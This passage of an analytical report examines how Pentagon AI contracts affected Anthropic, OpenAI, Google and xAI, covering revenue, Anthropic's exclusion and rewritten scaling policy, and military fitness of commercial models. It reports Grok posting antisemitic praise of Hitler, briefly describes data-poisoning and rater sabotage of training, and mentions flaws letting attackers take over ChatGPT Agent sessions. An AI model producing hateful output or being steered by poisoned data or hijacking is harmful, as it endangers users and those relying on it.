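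Figures for defense's share of a developer's revenue also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. That puts its revenue for the first half of 2025 at about $1.2 billion. When it signed with the CDAO that July, $100 million a year would have been about 4% of its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the same sum would have been about 0.15%. An executive deciding in 2025 whether to please the Pentagon therefore had a larger share of revenue at stake than the 2026 figures suggest.

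Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's report on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. This is the best single figure for actual sales, because a company faces legal liability if it misleads investors in a prospectus. It covers all agencies, not just the Defense Department. By comparison, each of Anthropic's two largest customers accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

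### Sales through other companies

These figures probably miss some defense money, because federal records list a payment for Palantir's software under Palantir's name even if part of the payment is for Claude. Anthropic may also record that part as a sale to a private company. The "less than 1%" in the prospectus may or may not include such sales.

Defense sales through partners could be significant, because the Defense Department used Claude Gov through partners' platforms. ITPro reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. Most of the buyers were presumably ordinary businesses, but some may have been agencies or defense contractors.

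Google sells the Pentagon much more than Gemini. In December 2022 the department gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle places on a shared cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. Even if Google had won all of that work and done it in one year, it would have come to 2.6% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google is therefore not financially dependent on the Pentagon, even allowing for any plausible undercount of its defense revenue. An upper limit on defense revenue is harder to set for Anthropic and OpenAI.

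### Contractors, customers and investors

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue if all the government's measures stood and it could no longer do business with federal agencies or defense contractors. According to the court, the company expected the losses to include 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Defense Department.

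If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Anthropic would have lost at least about 10% of a year's revenue at the early 2026 rate. Direct government contracts brought in less than 1%, so by the company's own figures, most of the loss would have come from other customers.

The exclusion still in force covers any use of Claude in a defense contractor's work on a contract for the department. Four technology trade associations described the difficulty this creates in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Their members use Claude to write code, test products and find security flaws. A company often can't tell afterwards which lines of a program Claude helped to write, so it is hard to prove that none of Claude's work reaches the Pentagon.

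The risk also extends to companies that few people would call defense contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, a design software company, told investors in May 2026 that the dispute might harm its government sales because it had built AI features on Claude. Such a company has a reason to choose a model whose developer is on good terms with the government, even if the company itself does little government business.

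Commercial customers can become wary of a developer even when they have no legal reason to leave. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Contacting the company did not mean cancelling, however, and the court gave only one specific example of lost work, in which a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration.

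Investors raised similar concerns, but Anthropic still raised money. In November 2026, while the Defense Department was still excluding it, the company sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul. The next day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were already falling that morning, so the fall is poor evidence that his remarks hurt the price.

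Investors who wanted Anthropic to settle its dispute with the Pentagon would also have trouble forcing it to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. Investors can still sell shares or refuse to buy them, but that threat matters most to a company that needs cash, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion.

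Developers also depend on the Defense Department for the security clearances they need to handle its secrets. A developer that lost its clearance would have to give up classified work for every agency, and would lose the money it had spent on vetting and cleared staff. The loss would not affect its much larger commercial business.

### Exports, computing and regulation

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Jan Karstens, technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals and could only comply in time by switching the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

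No public evidence links the order to the dispute over military use. But the order took products away from paying customers around the world, which no Pentagon contracting officer could do, and a developer can face such an order even without a government contract. Fortune (2026) carried a warning that the episode could make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way.

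Anthropic's prospectus lists other forms of official pressure as risks. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that they include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees. Lawyers write such lists to cover every possibility, so a risk's inclusion is little evidence of how likely it is, but Anthropic could point to events of the past year to support several of these.

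Computing power may be the most sensitive point. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $44.9 billion with Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That monthly payment would be more than 15 times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

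All four suppliers do business with the US military. If Hegseth's February order against "any commercial activity with Anthropic" had taken effect as written, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their largest customers. Anthropic could have survived without the department's money, but it needs data centres to run Claude.

Suppliers kept working with Anthropic after the department excluded it. The company completed the Amazon agreement in April and the SpaceX agreements between May and October. By then the court had blocked Hegseth's order, so these agreements do not show what the suppliers would have done if the order had stood.

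The government also has some influence over chips and electricity. The developers depend heavily on advanced chips made in Taiwan, and trade restrictions could interrupt that supply, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. New data centres need permits and grid connections, though state and local officials control many of those. Anthropic's costs make any interruption more dangerous. Much of its infrastructure spending is fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use, so revenue can fall faster than costs.

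### What Anthropic's growth shows

Anthropic's revenue rose quickly after the government broke with it, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. thezvi, citing Bloomberg, gives $16.8 billion for the third, 45% more than in the second. This growth does not prove that losing the Pentagon as a customer cost the company nothing.

That conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because Anthropic's predicted losses assumed a complete, continuing ban. The full ban lasted only a few weeks, including the seven days Lin gave the government to appeal her order blocking it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

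The company might also have grown faster without the dispute. Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, drove much of the increase, and rapid growth in one product can obscure a loss of several hundred million dollars elsewhere. The third-quarter slowdown isn't clear evidence of harm either. thezvi attributes it to stronger rival models, customers' dislike of some Claude releases and perhaps a seasonal dip. The June export restrictions could also have contributed.

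Anthropic made its loss estimate while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm. The estimated range of 50–100% is very wide, and the court's ruling does not give the amount of defense-related revenue to which the range applies. Adevărul reports that Anthropic has since claimed the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, but no court has confirmed that sum.

A better test would compare Anthropic customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar customers that don't, before and after February 2026. If spending on Claude grew more slowly among the contractors, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the damage done through them. It would still leave out the effect of customers in both groups who left because of the publicity or signed up because they admired the refusal. Anthropic has the data to make this comparison but has not published one.

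### Two theories of dependence

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that an organisation tends to give way to whoever controls something it needs. The pressure to do so is stronger when the resource is important, when the other party can freely decide who gets it, and when there are few other sources. A resource can be important without being large. Electricity may be a small part of an office's costs, but the office can't work without it.

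By this test, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depended little on Pentagon revenue, since it was a small part of their income and they had millions of other customers. They depended much more on permission to sell their models, which the Commerce Department could withhold at short notice and Anthropic could not get elsewhere. The theory therefore implies that the government's influence comes mostly from its role as a regulator rather than as a customer.

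A customer has buyer power when it can demand better terms because the seller would find it hard to replace the sale. The Defense Department has very little buyer power over a developer as a whole, but it has more over the part of the company that does classified work, because only a few agencies buy such work and the department is by far the largest. The managers who run that business may depend on the Pentagon even though the company doesn't, and they are often the people who negotiate with it.

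The developers' responses to the department's terms mostly did not match the share of revenue each had at stake. Google had the smallest share at stake, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, yet Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI, according to press reports. Anthropic had roughly twice OpenAI's share at stake and was the only one to refuse. Only xAI came close to the expected pattern, since it had the largest share at stake and accepted the "any lawful use" standard before Google did.

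Four companies are too few to disprove a theory, but the size of the contracts does not explain these choices. Google and OpenAI may have wanted later contracts, which could be much larger than the 2025 awards, or feared the government's other powers, or agreed that elected officials should decide. The revenue figures are not enough to determine which of these motives mattered.

### Evidence from Air Force awards

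A contract can also change a company beyond the money it brings in. The best causal evidence comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021), which studied Air Force research awards to small businesses. It compared applicants that scored just high enough to win with those that narrowly missed, since the two groups should be much alike in other ways. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because better companies are more likely to win.

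In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for a particular technology. In the open competitions it introduced in 2018, companies proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win later defense contracts outside the small-business programme. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these, but made the company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

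The design of a contract may affect a developer's dependence on the military more than its size does. A company that builds what the military specifies can come to depend on military awards, while one that adapts its own product can use the award to find other customers. The CDAO agreements look more like the second case, since the developers started with commercial models and had considerable freedom to suggest uses.

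The effects would probably be smaller for a frontier developer. An unknown company with 20 employees gains credibility from an Air Force award, whereas OpenAI and Google were already famous and could raise billions without one. The findings apply better to the small companies that build military products on the developers' models. If their investors treat Pentagon approval as a good sign, those companies have a strong reason to choose a model that the Pentagon accepts.

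### What removing Claude cost the Pentagon

The Defense Department depended on Anthropic too, and kept using Claude in the war with Iran after ordering its removal. There is no public official figure for the total cost of removing Claude, and the best available evidence comes from contractors.

The trade associations told the appeals court that some members had found no workable substitute for Claude for certain tasks. They said that in some cases a replacement would need at least six months of development and retraining to reach the same level of security. The associations were supporting Anthropic and did not name the companies, so these may be the worst examples. But their account fits what an unnamed official said in February, that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

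The department made the change harder by allowing almost no exceptions. Only its chief information officer could grant one, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", to an office that had a plan for managing the risk and could show that no alternative existed. Contractors had up to 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied, but according to TechNet, officials asked many of them to start within days or weeks.

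Who pays to rebuild a working product depends on the contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears the cost, though it may recover some of it by charging more in its next bid. Under a contract that reimburses expenses, the company can bill the Pentagon directly. In either case, rebuilding the product takes up time that engineers could have spent improving it.

The department's need for Anthropic continued after the removal order. In April 2026, about six weeks after the exclusion, news reports indicated that the department's National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited those reports. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said that the government as a whole was handling it, according to Freedom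 Bunker.

That is strong evidence that the department could not get everything it wanted elsewhere. But its dependence on Anthropic for ordinary tasks was falling. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on classified systems, so Anthropic's bargaining position was probably strongest in the weeks before the break. When asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He did not rule out other uses, although the deadline for removing Claude had passed on 1 September.

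## Whether the contracts changed safety priorities

Even a contract that brings in little money can affect how a developer handles safety. The company might drop a safeguard the customer dislikes, assign its researchers to the customer's concerns, or agree to tests it would otherwise have avoided.

| Possible effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts weaken safety commitments | A developer drops a safeguard while negotiating with a customer that wants it gone, or wins work despite unsafe behaviour | Developers drop the same safeguards for reasons unrelated to military work |
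| Contracts redirect safety work towards security | Research on weapons, hacking and theft of models grows after a contract begins, and more of it becomes secret | The work began earlier, or with agencies that were not customers |
| Contracts strengthen safety | Government testers find faults that developers then fix, and unreliable models lose orders | Models enter service without adequate tests, or failures carry no penalty |

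More than one of these could be true of the same company. Competition between developers and shifts in American politics could also explain much of the evidence, so it matters when each change happened and which agency was involved.

The clearest sign that safety priorities weakened is in the terms of use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions while negotiating with the Defense Department, and the other three developers accepted "any lawful use". It is harder to tell whether the contracts also affected how the companies train, test and release their models.

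### Grok's antisemitic posts and xAI's award

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind Grok's account on the social network X. The change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The CDAO announced xAI's award on 14 July.

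xAI said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports.

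The cause of the posts matters to a government customer. If they came from old instructions, xAI could avoid the problem in Grok for Government by writing new instructions. If the fault lay in the trained model, every version built on it could have the same problem.

Jewish Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth that month about Musk's possible influence over the government version of Grok. They called the posts "widespread, repeated, and shockingly detailed", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). On 10 September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI would do under it, how the department would use Grok, and who would be accountable for failures, according to her office. She also saw no sign that the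 contract limited what Musk could do with the data xAI collected.

Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that xAI's award was a political favour. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from her office, cites reports that the department had not considered xAI before March 2025. But Mathews notes that in June, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts. The award came a month later, which makes favouritism seem less likely. The CDAO may have wanted every leading American developer on its list.

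The episode doesn't show that xAI lowered its standards to win the contract. Grok's loose filters were public knowledge by February 2025, when Vox reported that the chatbot would give advice on committing murder. Musk had marketed Grok as "unfiltered", so competition for users explains the filters better than military work does. The CDAO had been taking pitches since 1 May, so it had probably settled the agreement before the posts appeared. The award does show that the posts did not lead the department to delay its announcement.

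The department's decision in February 2026 to allow Grok on classified systems is stronger evidence. By then the National Security Agency had reviewed Grok and found security concerns that did not apply to other models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by feeding it false or biased data. Warren's letter lists the GSA among the agencies that had raised concerns, although a GSA official had said in September that Grok 4 met the agency's guidelines. The two assessments may have covered different versions of Grok or different risks.

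Warren asked whether the department had tested or evaluated Grok at all. Her account relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the department may have dealt with the concerns privately. If the reporting is right, a poor safety record did not keep xAI out of classified work in the same week that Hegseth threatened Anthropic over its limits on use. Politics and the department's need for suppliers that accepted its terms explain this better than the 2025 contract does.

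### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing its models from causing catastrophes, since September 2023. Early versions defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

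On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer bound it to pause in this way. Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum on the same day, so the change could easily be read as a concession. A source "familiar with the matter" denied any connection, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, but the denial is weak evidence because the source is unnamed and may be from the company.

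The scaling policy governs when Anthropic may develop and release a model, while Hegseth wanted to change what the military could do with one. Dropping the pause pledge met none of his demands, which Amodei refused two days later. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviewers, so the company must have started drafting it well before the meeting.

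Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI, was a collective action problem in which one developer pausing while its rivals continue may make the world no safer, because less careful companies then lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself, though he credited it with admitting this openly.

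Competition explains the rewrite much better than the contract does, though the Pentagon's preferences could still have mattered indirectly. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to deploy new models within 30 days of release, and a developer that pauses has no new model to supply. But a pause would also drive away commercial customers, who provide almost all of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's changelog shows that the company kept the rewrite's basic structure through four further revisions by July, months after it had lost the department's business.

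### Nuclear and cyber misuse

Anthropic's best-known safety work with the government concerns nuclear weapons. In August 2025 the company announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

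A company can't easily do this work alone, because the information that would make an answer dangerous is often classified. Officials know what to look for but don't run the chatbot. Employees with security clearances can work with both the classified information and the chatbot, which makes them valuable for safety research as well as for sales.

This collaboration began before the CDAO agreement. Anthropic had tested a model with the Energy Department in 2024, a year before the award. OpenAI's work with the Defense Department's research agency on securing software also came before its CDAO agreement, though that project was military work too.

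Political concern had made weapons of mass destruction a safety priority before the contracts. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal trace these thresholds to fears that a powerful model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Khlaaf had criticised OpenAI's policy change in January 2024.

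They objected that this focus drew attention away from militaries' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, finding targets and reconnaissance. Their point fits what developers publish. Anthropic's system cards report tests of whether a commercial model could help a user build a weapon, but there are no comparable public results on how often Claude Gov might mislead an officer about what is in a building.

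Military work adds to this imbalance because results from classified systems usually stay secret. But the emphasis on weapons and hacking began earlier, and it is reasonable because a model sold to the public can reach millions of people, including a few who want to cause mass deaths.

Developers also have reason to work with the government to protect their models' weights from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in 2024 that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that takes this threat seriously may want close ties with those agencies even if it expects little money from them. The evidence supports a shift towards security, but developers' fears and government policy account for most of that shift. Figures on how each company's safety staff divided their time before and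 after the awards would better test whether the contracts changed priorities.

### Tests by government

The best example of government testing that improved a product comes from the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, which was not buying the product. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

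This scrutiny was useful, but a Pentagon contract did not cause it. The centre had reason to publicise a flaw, and OpenAI had reason to fix it because ordinary customers used the product.

Shortly before the 2025 awards, the Defense Department cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half, according to Khlaaf in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The office checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. Khlaaf said such checks usually take much longer than the department had spent on the four awards. She accepted that some experiments and research projects don't need them, but thought the work under these awards did, because the department had announced it as a response to "critical national security challenges".

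That criticism is somewhat early for agreements that began with $2 million for prototypes, since a prototype gives the department something to test. It applies more strongly to models that staff already use. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat said that, given the urgency, measures to keep users alert "maybe" had not been put in place. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring AI's effects on its users.

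Testing a general-purpose model is also difficult. On the HalluLens benchmark, frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, according to War on the Rocks. Results vary so much between tasks that a good score on one is weak evidence of performance on another. A commercial model may also change many times a year, so a single test before it enters service is not enough. Claude Gov avoids part of this problem because the installed model stays the same until the department approves a replacement.

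Military users demand reliability, but an engineer might call a model reliable if it gives correct answers, while a commander may care more that it does what he asks. In March 2026 Emil Michael described his "holy cow" moment on finding "dozens of restrictions" in the department's older AI contracts, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026). Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) argues that the department increasingly puts full access to the technology ahead of traditional concerns about reliability.

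Hegseth's January strategy fits that description. Its section on responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. A developer that wants to please the Defense Department has a stronger reason to remove refusals than to reduce errors. Removing a mistaken refusal can make a model better, as it did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it doesn't make its answers more accurate.

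Public attention had a clearer effect. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on Friday 27 February. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% the next day, and Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). On Monday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added the ban on intentional domestic surveillance to its published terms.

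The contract therefore ended up protecting Americans better than it had at first. The company's fear of losing customers and its reputation probably mattered more than anything the Pentagon asked for. Foreigners gained no similar protection. According to a University of Oxford commentary, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of people in other countries, and the parties negotiated any safeguards hastily and without congressional oversight.

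### Are commercial models fit for military use?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the armed forces may need to keep commercial models out of military systems. Their case depends more on how developers build the models than on what a contract permits.

Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text and images, including personal information from websites and data brokers. An attacker can sometimes recover parts of that material by sending a model many questions and studying the answers. Personal data that is useful for advertising can also help an army find targets. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore worry that a foreign military could use an American model against the people whose data it contains.

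Their second concern is sabotage. Someone can plant false material on websites in the hope that a developer will later train on it. A contractor who rates a model's answers during training can deliberately give false ratings. Developers can't trace all of this data and labour to its source, whereas military engineers normally have to document each part of a critical system. Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, had similarly warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

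A separate military model could have better records of where its data came from, but it would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could see its answers might still extract information.

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have changed the meaning of "safety". In engineering, a system is safe if the risk of harm in a particular use is low enough for society to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed risk analysis methods during the Cold War. Starr thought technical experts should estimate a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

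In AI companies, by contrast, "safety" often means that a model follows its developers' intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and West say that the companies also borrow engineering terms and change them:

- A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target, when the target should come first.
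- Red-teaming in computer security means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use it for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

Officials who hear these terms may think a model has passed tests that it has not. Khlaaf and West compare general AI benchmarks to testing "vehicles" in general, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft.

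Engineers can express the required standard as a safety integrity level. At level 1, the lowest, a safety function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, compared with 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4. If a force relied on one automated check for each of 1,000 targets, it could expect 10 to 100 failures at level 1. At level 4, it could expect one failure for every 10,000 to 100,000 targets.

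The HalluLens results would not reach even level 1, which shows why being usually right is a poor standard for a weapon. The comparison is rough, because HalluLens tests how models answer factual questions, not how they check targets, and a complete system may catch the model's errors.

### How strong the replies are

The simplest reply to Khlaaf and West is that most military work isn't targeting. A mistake in a draft memo wastes a few minutes, so a model unfit for choosing targets may be adequate for office work. Their own principle that engineers should judge each use separately supports this. It also means that approval for paperwork should not carry over to intelligence or strike planning.

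Supporters of military AI can also argue that people make mistakes, and that a model only needs to do better than a tired analyst. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test for unfamiliar errors, but the comparison with people still matters. If fewer civilians died when a model and a human checker worked together than when people worked alone, refusing to use the model would also do harm. The department would need field results to make this case, and it has not published any.

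The department's main reply is that delay is dangerous because an adversary may adopt the technology first. Khlaaf and West answer that hurried adoption could weaken the United States by filling its military systems with exploitable faults. Neither side has shown how large the risk it warns about is.

Special government versions address some of the security concerns. For example, an adversary can't normally question a model on a classified network. But the adversary may be able to study a commercial model from the same developer, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed on one model also worked on others. Isolating a model also doesn't protect it from false material already in its training data.

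People who disagree about whether the definition of safety changed are partly answering different questions. A developer releasing a chatbot to the public reasonably asks what the worst user could do with it, while an officer planning to use it in a command centre should ask how it might fail there. Companies do harm when they present an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Anthropic's Amodei was addressing the second question in February 2026 when he said frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

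Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot at George Mason University, agreed with him about the weapons but not about who was to blame. She argues that generative AI should not "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". She told the Associated Press, in the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that she blamed Anthropic and the department equally, Anthropic for exaggerating what its models could do and the department for firing people who would have advised against bad uses.

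Models have improved since the two papers appeared, so the papers' evidence on accuracy may be out of date. The argument about tracing data and labour is less dated, because the data and labour behind a more capable model can be just as hard to trace.

Khlaaf and West describe a real problem that predates the 2025 agreements. Their paper was published in April, before the CDAO signed any of the four, and it criticised safety frameworks that developers had written since 2023. They blame the idea of an AI race with China, which both companies and politicians had promoted. The agreements mattered because they gave the methods in those frameworks a role in military purchasing.

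### Protest by employees

TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, had signed a letter that May asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They were concerned about reports that Google was selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. The protest was a response to other contracts, since the CDAO agreements came a year later.

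The 2024 letter from DeepMind employees did not stop Google from moving further into military work. The company removed its pledge on weapons nine months later and accepted the Pentagon's award in July 2025. In 2018, a petition from thousands of employees had helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven. The smaller 2024 protest is not perfectly comparable, because DeepMind is only one part of Google and rivals were by then entering the military market.

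On 13 March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. It was one of 12 supporting briefs that outsiders had submitted by 17 March, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The docket lists 149 people behind a brief from former judges but gives no number for the employees, describing them only as acting "in their personal capacities". The brief is therefore good evidence that some staff objected, but not of how many. The employees were responding to the government's punishment of Anthropic, so politics explains the brief better than the 2025 contracts do.

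Employees can influence a developer without signing anything, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can leave for a rival. Anthropic told the court that removing its limits on Claude "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that recruits people by promising such limits would probably lose some of them if it dropped the limits, so it has a reason to resist a customer that provides little of its revenue.

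One resignation connected with these deals was that of the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, who had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety. He stepped down partly because he thought "safety and governance had become an afterthought" in the push to expand AI, according to the report that Warren cited in her March letter. Warren asked the department to summarize his concerns and identify those it had not addressed.
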